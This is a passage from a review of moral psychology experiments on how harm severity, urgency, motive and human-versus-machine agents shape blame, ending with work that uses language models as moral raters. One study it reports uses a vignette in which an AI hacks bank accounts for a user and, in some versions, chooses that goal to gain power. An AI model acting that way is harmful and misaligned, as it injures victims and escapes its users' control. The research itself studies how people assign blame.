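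The effect of imminence is difficult to isolate because more time usually allows more alternatives. If a diabetic will run out of insulin tonight, breaking into a closed pharmacy may be the only choice, but if the insulin will last ten days, the break-in looks unnecessary because somebody could order more. An experimenter could remove this difference by setting the story in a village that snow has cut off for a month. The only insulin is in the locked pharmacy, the owner is out of reach, and the patient will certainly die without it, either tonight or in ten days. If participants were still more willing to excuse the break-in for the patient who would die tonight, imminence would have some weight of its own. If they judged both break-ins alike, its usual importance would probably come from ruling out alternatives.

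### What a quick decision says about someone

Urgency can also change what people think of the agent. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro studied one way this might happen in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013). In one experiment, participants read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do with it, and the other decided only after long thought. Participants thought worse of the quick one when both men kept the money, and better of him when both returned it. They took a quick decision as a sign that the man was certain, and a second experiment suggested that certainty made his motives seem less mixed.

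Deciding quickly could therefore improve or worsen people's opinions of the driver with the bleeding passenger. Someone who thinks it was right to run the light may see an instant decision as devotion to the passenger, and may find a driver who weighed the odds first rather cold, while someone who thinks it was wrong may see the instant decision as indifference to cyclists. In sacrificial dilemmas, where people disagree about which choice is moral, a quick decision could make their opinions of the agent more extreme in both directions.

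This is an inference, because Critcher and colleagues varied how quickly people decided, not how much time they had. A driver who has ten minutes to think but decides in two seconds seems very sure, whereas a driver with only two seconds has to decide that fast despite any doubts. Urgency might therefore leave judges less sure what the choice reveals about the driver's character. To test this, researchers could describe the same two-second decision to all participants, tell only some of them that the driver had just two seconds, and ask separately about the act and the driver.

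## Judges who are hurried, distracted, or differ in age, culture and training

Someone who has ten seconds to judge a driver who hit a cyclist may not work out what the driver knew or intended, and may go by the cyclist's injuries instead. If outcomes matter more whenever it is hard to think about the agent's mind, then hurried or distracted adults, young children, and people who rarely speculate about one another's thoughts should all judge accidents unusually harshly.

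This could happen in two ways. A judge might fail to notice that the driver hit the cyclist by accident, or might notice and give that fact little weight. In the first case, the judge has misunderstood the driver's intent. The outcome gains weight at the expense of the agent only in the second case. Researchers can't tell these cases apart unless they also ask participants what the agent intended.

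### Time limits

Most experiments with time limits have used sacrificial dilemmas to test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model. In this model, people react quickly and emotionally against harming someone, but need slower, deliberate thought to weigh the lives saved. Hurried people should therefore give more weight to harm caused and less to harm averted, which would make them less willing to accept killing one person to save five.

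In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested whether time pressure changes moral judgements, using 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. One group had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Everyone judged four dilemmas. Two were the lever and footbridge cases. In the third, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the fourth, an overloaded lifeboat will sink unless someone throws an injured passenger overboard. The table shows how many people thought the sacrifice morally right.

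| Dilemma | Under time pressure | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. It is compatible with hurry raising acceptance by up to about seven percentage points, but barely compatible with hurry lowering it, which is what the model predicts. The model also predicts the largest fall in dilemmas like the footbridge, where acceptance rose. Some hurried participants may have answered carelessly, which would move a low figure towards 50%, but that can't explain the result in the lever dilemma, where acceptance moved further from 50%.

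A 35-second limit may not hurry people much. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) used the same limit for questions of similar length, and people took only 21 seconds on average. Its 1,501 participants judged proposals that many people find repugnant but that would use resources more efficiently, such as allowing the sale of kidneys. They favoured the efficient option 33% of the time under pressure and 31% after a delay, which was again not a significant difference. Hurry did change how the same people divided money, though the limit for those decisions was seven seconds. Given a choice between 10 each for themselves and a stranger, or 11 for themselves and 19 for the stranger, 62% chose the equal split under pressure and 52% did after a delay.

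A tighter time limit still did not produce the predicted effect in *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024). Participants read each scenario at their own pace, and then some had only eight seconds to read the proposed sacrifice and accept or reject it. In dilemmas like the lever, those with the limit accepted 71% of the sacrifices, compared with 68% among those without it. In dilemmas like the footbridge, both groups accepted 22%. With only 53 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The limit interacted with personality only in how long people took to answer, with those prone to racing thoughts taking longer when they had unlimited time.

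Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, found a much larger effect, but on a different kind of decision. They asked 150 people whether they would abandon an important task to help someone in danger. Participants chose to help 34% of the time with no time limit, 62% with three seconds to decide and 69% with 1.9 seconds. Random key presses would move the figure towards 50% but not past it, so carelessness can't fully explain the rise. In a second experiment, the shortest limit raised helping from 19% to 35% for strangers and from 91% to 98% for friends. But nobody in these scenarios had harmed anyone, and participants were choosing what they themselves would do. The results may bear on how people act in emergencies, but not on how hurried people judge an agent.

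### Why the dual-process prediction has fared poorly

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 14,003 participants. Experimenters hurried, distracted or tired people, or encouraged them to think carefully. On average, people with more opportunity to deliberate were 0.06 standard deviations more willing to accept the sacrifice, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with more opportunity to deliberate would be more accepting only about 52% of the time.

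Even this small estimate may be too high. Small studies that contradicted the model seemed to be missing from the published literature, and when Rehren corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.02. The strongest support for the model comes from studies that included a check that their method had worked. Their average effect was 0.11, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. But this was not reliably different from the results of the other studies, and it is still small for a theory meant to explain why people disagree over pushing a man off a bridge.

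Some early evidence that utilitarian answers (those accepting the sacrifice) need more deliberate thought was weaker than it looked. Tinghög and colleagues describe an experiment by Greene's group in which 82 people judged dilemmas while searching for digits. The extra task did not change their judgements, but it slowed their utilitarian answers by 0.75 seconds, which the group took as support for this idea. Baron and colleagues later found that utilitarian answers are slower in dilemmas where few people give them, and that utilitarian and non-utilitarian answers take equally long when opinion is evenly divided. People may take longer over utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma because the choice is difficult for the few who give them.

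Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to how researchers interpret the answers. Researchers usually attribute every acceptance to weighing consequences and every refusal to an emotional reaction or a rule. But someone may refuse to push because of a mistake or some third kind of reasoning. If half the participants accept a sacrifice and half refuse, they could all be using the same error-prone process. Quinlan and Cohen also object that almost no result can refute the model, because a researcher who finds no effect can say that the dilemma did not arouse enough emotion.

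Defenders of the model can argue instead that time limits and distracting tasks fail to prevent deliberation. Rehren replies that the studies would then provide no evidence about the model, which would lose much of its experimental support. Either way, there is little reason to believe that hurrying people generally changes how they weigh harm caused against harm averted.

### Distracted people and accidents

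Distraction seems to matter more when people judge accidents. In *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2013) showed adults cartoons in which someone got hurt. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, a later review by the same group, one character caused the harm on purpose, another caused it by accident, and in a third case no one but the victim was responsible for it. Some participants did a demanding verbal task while they watched. Undistracted participants cared more about what the character intended than about who caused the harm, so they were lenient about accidents. Distracted participants cared more about who caused the harm and judged the accidental agent harshly.

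The distraction did not make participants worse at recognising intentions than at recognising who had caused the harm. Distracted people seem to notice the innocent intention but give it less weight, as Kupfer and colleagues also suggest. However, people can recognise that a harm was accidental and still think it was careless. Distracted people might be harsher partly because they assume that the character should have taken more care. Researchers would need to measure perceived negligence as well to rule that out.

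Martin, Buon and Cushman (2021), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent‐Based Moral Judgment*, found that distracted adults resemble young children in relying more on outcomes and in several other ways. According to Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, distraction made people judge accidents more harshly but did not affect their judgements of failed attempts to harm. It affected how wrong they thought the act was, but not how much punishment they thought the agent deserved.

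Distraction did not make people more lenient towards someone who tried to hurt a person and failed, which rules out the simplest explanation, that distracted people just care less about intentions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the difficult part of the judgement is overriding a reaction to harm when the agent meant well. A failed attempt causes no harm, so there is no such reaction to override. The difference between wrongness and punishment also makes some sense, because undistracted people rely heavily on intention when they judge wrongness but already punish accidents to some extent.

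In the formula for judgement, this is a limited kind of discounting, because the outcome reduces the weight of intention only when the harm is serious. In the invented blame ratings, an accidental death gets 4 points and a deliberate killing gets 7. If distraction raised the 4 to a 5 and changed nothing else, intention would add two points after a death instead of three, but still five after a bruise.

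Distraction can sometimes also affect what people think the agent intended. In their own two experiments, Zucchelli and colleagues used stories in which someone pursues a goal knowing that it will have a side effect they are not aiming at. People usually call such a side effect intentional if it is bad but not if it is good. Participants distracted by a second task were even less inclined to call good side effects intentional. This can't explain why distracted people condemn accidents, since the side effects were good, but it does mean that researchers shouldn't assume distraction leaves judgements of intention unchanged.

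It is still uncertain how far the accident findings generalise. Kupfer and colleagues cite only a few experiments for them, and the dual-process prediction also looked promising before larger studies appeared. The experiments they cite on moral judgement used distraction, so they don't directly show that a time limit would make people judge an accident more harshly. Repeating the study by Tinghög and colleagues with Cushman's burned-hand stories instead of trolley dilemmas would be a useful test.

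### People who prefer to think things over

In two online experiments, Schwartz and colleagues (2022, *Judging accidental harm*) measured whether people tended to reason deliberatively or intuitively, and varied the agent's intention and the severity of the harm. More deliberative people distinguished more sharply between good and bad intentions than more intuitive people did, and were more forgiving of accidents.

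The participants who were inclined to think carefully were more forgiving of someone who caused harm by accident when the harm was mild than when it was severe. This fits the idea that severe harm makes an innocent intention count for less, but a severe injury may instead have made the agent seem more careless.

Researchers can't randomly assign people a reasoning style, so deliberative people may differ from intuitive people in education or in how closely they read the stories. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that better reasoners might be quicker to recognise an innocent intention or better at combining it with the outcome. It is therefore harder here than in the experiments by Buon and colleagues to tell whether people differ in noticing the intention or in how much weight they give it.

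### Childhood and old age

Three-year-olds often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally, according to Kupfer and colleagues. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that between the ages of four and eight, children began using intention to decide how naughty someone was before they used it to decide how much punishment the person deserved. Their judgements of naughtiness then seemed to constrain their judgements of punishment. If children were only getting better at working out people's intentions, we might expect both judgements to change at the same time.

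Young children can also condemn someone even when they understand that the person meant no harm. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that this reflects children's priorities, as they may think people ought to be careful. In support of this, children judge accidents more harshly when they result from carelessness. A four-year-old who is angry about a broken toy may know that it was an accident but still think the other child should have looked where they were going.

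The wording of a question can make children seem more focused on outcomes than they are. Neuroscience News' *Study Challenges Widely Held View About Children's Moral Judgement* describes a study by Nobes and colleagues that asked about accidents and failed attempts using both a standard question and a rephrased version. Older children and adults judged almost entirely by outcome when asked the standard question, and almost entirely by intention when asked the rephrased one. Since adults also gave outcome-based answers, those answers can't be a sign of immaturity. Some of the apparent change in moral judgement during childhood may come from how children understand the question.

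Findings on old age conflict. Kupfer and colleagues report that people between about 60 and 90 condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do and are more likely to see it as negligent. That would be a partial return to the childhood pattern, again explained partly by negligence. But *Older adults' moral judgments are more influenced by malicious intent* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports research in which older adults were more lenient than younger adults about accidental harm and harsher about intentional harm. Differences between the stories participants judged could explain the conflict, particularly if some leave more room to suspect carelessness. Comparing age groups also can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different period.

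Kupfer and colleagues report that autistic participants, including some who understand false beliefs well, are more likely than others to judge accidental and deliberate harm equally punishable. When researchers make the agent's intention very obvious, autistic participants can judge much as other people do, which suggests that at least part of the difference lies in how easily the intention comes to mind. Autistic participants might also put more emphasis on whether the agent took care, but there is little evidence about how they judge negligence.

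### Ten societies

Anthropologists have described Pacific societies where people believe that nobody can truly know what another person is thinking. Disputes there tend to focus on what someone did and what resulted. Barrett and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Kupfer and colleagues, compared moral judgements in ten societies. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to the agent's mental states than people in the other eight, which were small-scale societies in the Global South.

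One explanation is that intentions are less useful to know when people can't choose whom they live and work with. Someone in Los Angeles can drop a malicious friend and keep a clumsy one, but someone whose relatives are also their neighbours and workmates may have to deal with both. Kupfer and colleagues add that focusing on outcomes may help prevent feuds. Two families can more easily agree that one man caused another's death than on whether he meant to.

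But these societies differ in many other ways, perhaps including schooling and experience of answering questions about invented characters. With two communities on one side and eight on the other, we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. People in close-knit societies can still consider motives. Among Turkana cattle raiders in East Africa, when someone is accused of deserting a raid, people discuss motives such as cowardice before anyone punishes the accused. Li and colleagues' Chinese outsiders also gave intention more weight than outcome in assigning blame, which would be surprising if collectivism were decisive. These young participants may not be typical of China, though.

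Judgements also varied within each of the ten societies. Barrett and Saxe later discussed the results, concluding that context mattered everywhere and warning against dividing societies into those that consider the mind and those that ignore it. They also noted that people in many societies condemn acts that pose serious risks to others whatever the agent intended. The type of act may therefore affect how much intention counts within a society as well as between societies. People who say that minds are unknowable may also form private opinions about intentions but think it improper to rely on them in public, and an experiment that asked only for a verdict would not reveal this.

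### Lawyers and the law

Lawyers learn to treat intention and outcome as separate questions, but Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found that legal experts still considered a harmful side effect more intentional when it was very bad than when it was only somewhat bad. If that carries over to the courtroom, an accused person could seem to have acted more intentionally because the harm happened to be worse. Severity would then raise the penalty by changing the assessment of the agent.

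Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues propose and test a less worrying explanation in *Not as Bad as Painted*. They suggest that the experts showed a version of the familiar tendency to call bad side effects intentional and good ones unintentional, and they argue that this tendency is compatible with some legal criteria for intention. The experts may have been responding to whether a side effect was clearly bad, rather than to how bad it was. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask experts to rate intention for the same foreseen side effect at several levels of severity, such as a sprain, a broken leg, a lost leg and a death. If the ratings rose from the sprain to the broken leg and then levelled off, Prochownik and colleagues' explanation would be more plausible. If they kept rising, severity itself would probably be affecting them.

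Sometimes the law deliberately sets intention aside. Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm without having intended it or been careless. Many jurisdictions used to excuse dog owners the first time their dog bit someone, assuming the owners could not have known it was dangerous. Kupfer and colleagues report that many have since made owners responsible for the first bite too. Similar rules cover nuclear power and aviation. One common justification is that the people who run such activities are best placed to prevent accidents.

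Lawmakers who adopt a strict liability rule decide in advance to give intention no weight for a certain kind of activity, so they are not overlooking it through haste or distraction. They base the decision on how dangerous the activity is, not on how badly a particular victim was hurt, and the same rule applies whether a dog leaves a scratch or kills a child. Strict liability is therefore poor evidence that severe harm outweighs intention when people assign blame. In civil cases it mainly determines who pays, and a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody thinks was the owner's fault.

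## Experiments that change who causes the harm

Researchers can test whether severe harm outweighs everything about the agent by keeping the harm constant and changing the agent's motive, character or relationship to whoever is judging, or by replacing the person with a machine. If judgements differ greatly, the agent still counts. A small difference could mean that the harm outweighs the agent, or that the experimenter changed the agent only slightly.

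### Motive and character

In Alicke's *Culpable Causation* (1992), 174 students read about John, a driver hurrying home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary gift. He was driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car, breaking its driver's collarbone and arm. The crash also had a second cause, which was either oil on the road, a branch hiding John's stop sign, or the other driver ignoring a stop sign. When asked to name the primary cause, 79% of the students who read about the cocaine chose John, compared with 49% of those who read about the gift.

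On a scale from 0 to 10, the cocaine raised John's average responsibility rating only from 6.10 to 6.98. The rating varied more with the second cause, averaging 4.13 when the other driver had ignored a stop sign, 7.84 with the oil and 7.67 with the branch. The other driver's fault changed the ratings about four times as much as John's motive did.

The comparison doesn't show that circumstances count for four times as much as the agent. The other driver's fault left John with less chance of preventing the crash, so it probably affected how people judged John too. The cocaine was also a mild test of how much the agent matters, because John meant no harm in either version. The injuries were the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of severity.

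The cocaine might have made people hold John more responsible directly, or by making them suspect that he was driving carelessly. Murray, O'Neill and colleagues tried to rule out such suspicions in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings* by specifying the agent's intentions first. They told 151 people that Jim had wronged his roommate in a small way, such as by taking his ice cream, and whether he did it by accident or on purpose. Participants rated Jim's blame, then learned something about his character and could revise their rating by up to three points either way. Learning of a vice such as dishonesty raised blame by an average of 1.76 points, while a virtue such as honesty lowered it by an average of 0.52.

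In a second experiment with 159 people, only relevant traits affected blame. Information about Jim's selfishness or selflessness moved it by 0.76 points in the expected direction, but information about his hygiene moved it by a negligible 0.14. People thought the relevant and irrelevant vices equally undesirable, so they weren't simply blaming Jim for being unpleasant.

These results suggest that character can affect blame even when the agent's intentions are clear. But giving people one new fact and asking whether it changes their answer may encourage them to change it. Murray and colleagues cite work by Sytsma in which character stopped affecting blame once the story made the agent's motives and intentions clear. The harms were also trivial, so Jim's dishonesty might matter much less if he had killed someone.

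Older evidence for a direct effect has a different weakness. *Moral judgment as information processing* criticises an experiment in which participants gave more blame to an unlikeable person who injured a woman. Participants rated how blameworthy the person was in general, so they may have been blaming the person for rudeness and lies as well as the injury. Murray and colleagues avoided this by asking how much blame Jim deserved for his specific action.

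People can also approve of an act while thinking worse of the person who did it. Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum found this in 2013 with two stories, one about someone who throws a dying man out of a lifeboat to stop it sinking, and one about a hospital administrator who buys equipment instead of paying for one child's expensive operation. Participants tended to think these decisions were right but took them as signs of poor character. The lives at stake apparently justified the act without improving people's opinion of the agent, which is close to an override. To show a true override, researchers would also need to vary the number of lives and find that approval of the act rose with it while opinions of the agent stayed the same.

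### Friends, opponents and oneself

A friend's offence may get a milder response than a stranger's. In *Punish or Protect?* (2020), Weidman, Sowden and colleagues asked people what they would do if someone close to them or someone more distant committed an offence such as theft or sexual harassment. People expected to be more protective of those close to them, and the difference was larger when the offence was severe.

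So greater severity made it matter more who the offender was, the opposite of what we would expect if severe harm made people disregard everything else. But people can protect a friend from punishment and still blame them, and many participants planned to discipline the person themselves. A severe offence also brings a heavier penalty, so people have more reason to protect a friend even if they blame the friend as much as they would a stranger.

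Group membership can change how much weight people give an excuse, as it did for the strong US partisans in the experiment by Monroe and Malle that Kupfer and colleagues cite. This can happen even when the harm is no worse. If someone discounts an opponent's excuse, their judgement will stay closer to what the harm alone would suggest. The outcome may then seem to have outweighed the agent, even though the cause would be the judge's hostility rather than the severity of the harm.

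People seem to pay more attention to circumstances when they imagine being the agent. In an experiment with 360 people, *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* compared accidents in which participants imagined either themselves or a stranger driving, in good or bad conditions. The conditions affected how much participants blamed the situation only when they imagined themselves driving. Neither the conditions nor the driver's identity reliably changed how much they blamed the driver's disposition.

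### Humans and machines

In their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues used dozens of scenarios to compare people's reactions to humans and machines that did the same things with the same results. They concluded that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their outcomes. If a driver and a self-driving car each swerved to avoid a dog and hit a cyclist, people would presumably give the driver more credit than the car for trying to avoid the dog.

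Part of the difference may arise because participants attributed a wide range of intentions to humans but a narrow range to machines. If perceived intention hardly changes from one machine scenario to the next, it can't explain much of the variation in judgements of machines, even if a machine's clear intent to harm would matter a great deal to people.

Other studies fit the conclusion less well. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) adapted stories about human wrongdoers to feature artificial agents. In one story, a dog-training robot replaced a human trainer who jabs a dog. People blamed artificial agents less than humans for every kind of violation. Their blame also depended more on the agent's ability and intention when the agent was artificial, except in the stories about harm. Perhaps people judge machines mainly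 by results when someone gets hurt, but not when a machine cheats or disobeys.

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, describe a study by Stuart and Kneer about a human or robot that unknowingly pollutes groundwater. When no harm resulted, people thought the robot's action was more wrong than the human's. If they judged machines mainly by outcomes, the harmless outcome should have made them judge the robot less harshly.

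Laakasuo and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people. In most of them, a patient has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake. A human or artificial doctor turns off life support or keeps it on, and participants rate their approval of the decision from 1 to 7. The table shows how much more they approved when the doctor was human.

| Patient and decision | Extra approval for the human |
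|---|---|
| In a coma, support turned off (English speakers) | 0.76 |
| In a coma, support turned off (Czech speakers) | 0.52 |
| In a coma, support kept on (both groups) | No reliable difference |
| Conscious, asks doctor to remove the respirator | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Conscious, three other procedures | More than 0.44 for each |
| In a coma, competent doctor turns support off | 0.15 (not significant) |
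| In a coma, competent doctor keeps support on | 0.47 |

In the experiment with English speakers, turning support off instead of keeping it on raised approval by an average of 0.48 points, while replacing the robot with a human raised it by about 0.38, averaged over both decisions. These averages imply that the decision changed approval by nearly 0.9 points for the human doctor but only about 0.1 for the robot. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines by results.

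Laakasuo and colleagues say in their abstract that the gap between human and AI doctors disappears when euthanasia is active, as when a doctor gives a lethal injection or removes a respirator at the patient's request. Their results support this only in part. For lethal sedation, people still approved of the human doctor significantly more. For removing the respirator, the difference of 0.29 was not significant, but the true difference could be from slightly below zero to about 0.7. The gap also didn't vary significantly between the four procedures, so it may be just as large for removing the respirator as for the others.

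Doubts about the robot's competence may explain some of the gap. When the story praised the doctor's work, people approved of humans and robots about equally for turning support off. But a gap then appeared for keeping support on, which such doubts can't explain. None of Laakasuo and colleagues' hypotheses held consistently, and they call the whole series exploratory. It seems fairly clear that people often prefer humans to make these decisions, but when and why they do is much less certain.

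### Who programmed it, and who gave the order

Reminding people that machines act on other people's decisions can change their moral judgements. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless it is diverted onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Of those asked about a repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible for him to divert the train, and the same percentage of those asked about an advanced repair robot thought it permissible for the robot. With about 250 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of about eight percentage points in either direction.

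Approval of the robot's action fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed it. When participants judged the engineers for programming the robot to divert the train, 62.9% approved. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to stricter standards because they have time to think, while someone at the scene must decide under pressure. If so, urgency partly excuses the repairman but can't excuse the engineers. This explains the robot result less well, because the robot acted in the same emergency whether or not the story mentioned the engineers. Mentioning them may have reminded participants that someone had decided in advance to let a machine kill.

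In this experiment, 89 people thought that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. Nichols and Mallon's participants could similarly approve of breaking a moral rule.

A machine's user may also share the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the blame that the user and the AI deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100.

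| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User told the AI to make money; AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The hacking caused financial losses in every version, but the user received 37 more points of blame when the user had ordered it. Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference, even though the AI chose it to gain power.

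When both agents are human, people usually blame the one who commits a crime more than the one who solicits it, as *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* found. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants blamed the user more for ordering the hacking because a human accomplice could refuse, whereas an AI following instructions seems to have little choice. But when they swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause, even when the two did the same thing. So both the agent's role and whether the agent is human or an AI seem to matter.

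When the developer was added to the story, people saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they did not see the AI as less of a cause. The size of a harm therefore doesn't seem to set a fixed total of responsibility that people divide among the contributors. A serious harm with many contributors could lead people to blame several of them heavily.

### Punishing an algorithm

People will give up their own money to punish an algorithm that treats them unfairly. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, describes experiments in which more than 6,000 participants tended to get as angry with unfair machines as with unfair humans and to retaliate as often. In the underlying paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026), Eng and Yam conclude that punishing a machine doesn't consistently restore people's sense of justice as well as punishing a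 human does. Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice was done if the machine sounded hurt or promised fairer offers.

The difference in satisfaction, while inconsistent, suggests that the kind of agent can matter, even though equal rates of punishment might mean that people respond only to the unfair treatment. People could also retaliate equally often for different reasons, perhaps to teach a human a lesson and to vent their anger at a machine.

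A human and a machine can also provoke different reactions to the same harm. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. People were even more forgiving when told how the AI had learned its bias from past data. One possible reason, which Maninger and Shank mention in discussing earlier work, is that people hesitate to attribute prejudice to a machine. Prejudice makes a refused loan seem worse, but an unfair offer of money may seem equally insulting from a human or a machine. The two sets of experiments also measured different things, and a person who feels less outrage can still want to punish.

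### Why effect sizes are hard to compare

These factors can't be reliably ranked by the size of their effects, because the experiments measured different judgements and changed the factors by different amounts. John's motive changed his responsibility rating by 0.9 points out of 10, while the children's deaths in Nobes and Martin's leaf-pile experiment changed Cynthia's punishment rating by 5.35 points on a scale of the same length. The second effect is about six times as large, but the gap between broken sticks and two dead children is also much wider than the gap between a man hiding a gift and a man hiding cocaine.

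An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we score the badness of an intention and the severity of a harm from 0 to 10. Each extra point of bad intention adds 0.5 points of blame, and each extra point of severity adds 0.3. Anna and Ben both study people who judge this way, but they compare different cases.

| Researcher | Intentions compared | Harms compared | Effect of intention | Effect of harm |
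|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 and 6 | 0 and 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

Anna will report that harm matters three times as much as intention, and Ben will report that intention matters about eight times as much as harm. Both are correct about the cases they used. Dividing each effect by the spread of the ratings wouldn't reconcile their results, because it would leave these ratios unchanged.

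The disagreement looks even larger when researchers report how much of the variation each factor explains. When a factor has two versions with equal numbers of participants, the variation it explains depends on the square of the difference between the two averages. Anna would find that harm explains nine times as much variation as intention, while Ben would find that intention explains nearly seventy times as much as harm. Squaring also makes some real results look more lopsided than they are. In Cushman's burned-hand experiments, belief explained 50% of the variation in blame and harm explained 22%, but belief changed the average rating only about 1.5 times as much as harm did.

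Comparing a human with a machine is also difficult because they don't differ along a single scale. The result depends on what sort of machine the story describes and what else it mentions. Chen and Xie found no difference in permissibility between a repairman and a robot, but a difference of nine percentage points when they mentioned the robot's engineers. They also kept the deaths at four and one, so we can't tell from their experiment whether nine points is large compared with the effect of saving more miners.

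A better approach is to ask how much of one factor would make up for a change in another. Laakasuo and colleagues did this in an experiment with 1,097 people about an AI doctor that turns off life support. They varied the accuracy of the AI's past predictions from 77% to 97%, and whether it could explain its method. Approval was 0.21 points higher when the AI could explain itself, and the researchers estimated that 12 extra percentage points of accuracy would have the same effect. Accuracy therefore mattered more than explainability across the full range of 20 percentage points. If they had varied accuracy only from 85% to 90%, it would have seemed to matter less than half as much as explainability, but the 12-point estimate should have stayed about the same.

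This works only if each extra point of accuracy has roughly the same effect. In the invented example, Anna and Ben would also agree on the relative weight of intention and harm, since one step of intention has the same effect as about 1.7 steps of harm in both of their studies.

Researchers could estimate a similar rate for John's crash by giving separate groups versions in which he is hiding either the gift or the cocaine, and the harm to the other driver ranges from a bruise to death. They could then work out how much worse the harm would have to be for John to get as much blame when hiding the gift as when hiding the cocaine. The bigger the increase needed, say from a broken arm to death rather than to a broken leg, the more his motive would count relative to the severity of the harm. They would need to repeat the comparison for punishment, where the answer could be quite different.

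## Language models given controlled versions of moral cases

To find out how much worse a harm must be to offset a better motive, researchers need many versions of the same story and usually a new group of participants for each one. Language models, AI systems trained on text that answer written questions, can judge thousands of versions in a day for much less money. If each version starts a new conversation, a model's earlier answers can't influence its later ones. But researchers can use these answers to learn about people only if the same details affect the judgements of both, so some have also tested people on the same stories.

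### Turning a model into a rater

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can estimate how likely it is to give each answer by asking repeatedly. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using short dilemmas that offer two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". They used three question formats: a choice between A and B, a comparison with a one-word answer, and a request to write out the preferred action. They presented the two actions in both orders for each format and asked each of the six resulting versions ten times, which gave 60 answers per dilemma.

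The model's probability of breaking the rule was the share of its answers that chose the rule-breaking action. Because the order of the actions was swapped, a model that always picked the first one listed would score 0.5 instead of seeming to have firm moral views.

To measure the effect of a detail, Sauter and Schirmer defined the contextual preference shift:

shift = P(break the rule, changed story) − P(break the rule, original story)

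Suppose a model breaks the rule in 12 of 60 answers to the original story, and in 18 of 60 when the person in danger is a relative. The probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, so the shift is 0.1, or ten percentage points. Like *b* and *c* in the formula for judgement, the shift measures the effect of changing one detail from a fixed starting point.

Sixty answers give a rough estimate for a single dilemma. If a model is equally likely to choose either action in both versions, chance alone produces a shift of nine percentage points or more about a third of the time. Averaging over 269 dilemmas reduces this error to about half a point. But asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, so extra answers only measure that model more precisely. A more general result requires more stories and more models.

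When a model never gave a usable answer in one of the formats, Sauter and Schirmer set its probability for that format to 0.5. A model that refuses both versions of a story will therefore appear unaffected by the change, and one that refuses only the original may appear to have changed its judgement when it has only started answering. Most models failed to give a usable answer less than 5% of the time, so this probably had little effect on the averages.

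Earlier projects had compared models with people in similar ways. *MoCa* (2023) used stories from published psychology experiments to test whether the details that affect people's judgements also affect models. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) used a model to write dilemmas from a template, to vary the details systematically. It included only mild harms because severe harm had obscured the effects of the other factors. This suggests that severity can outweigh those factors, but the limits of the rating scale may also have obscured their effects.

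Four studies from 2026 changed other combinations of details. Sauter and Schirmer added information about what was at stake or who was in danger. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varied how serious a crime was and how close the witness was to the criminal. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce asked who should receive a scarce treatment when one patient had damaged their own health. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* covers workplace decisions, some of which cause harm sooner than others. None of the four studies varied severity, urgency and the agent independently.

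| Topic | Severity | Urgency | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
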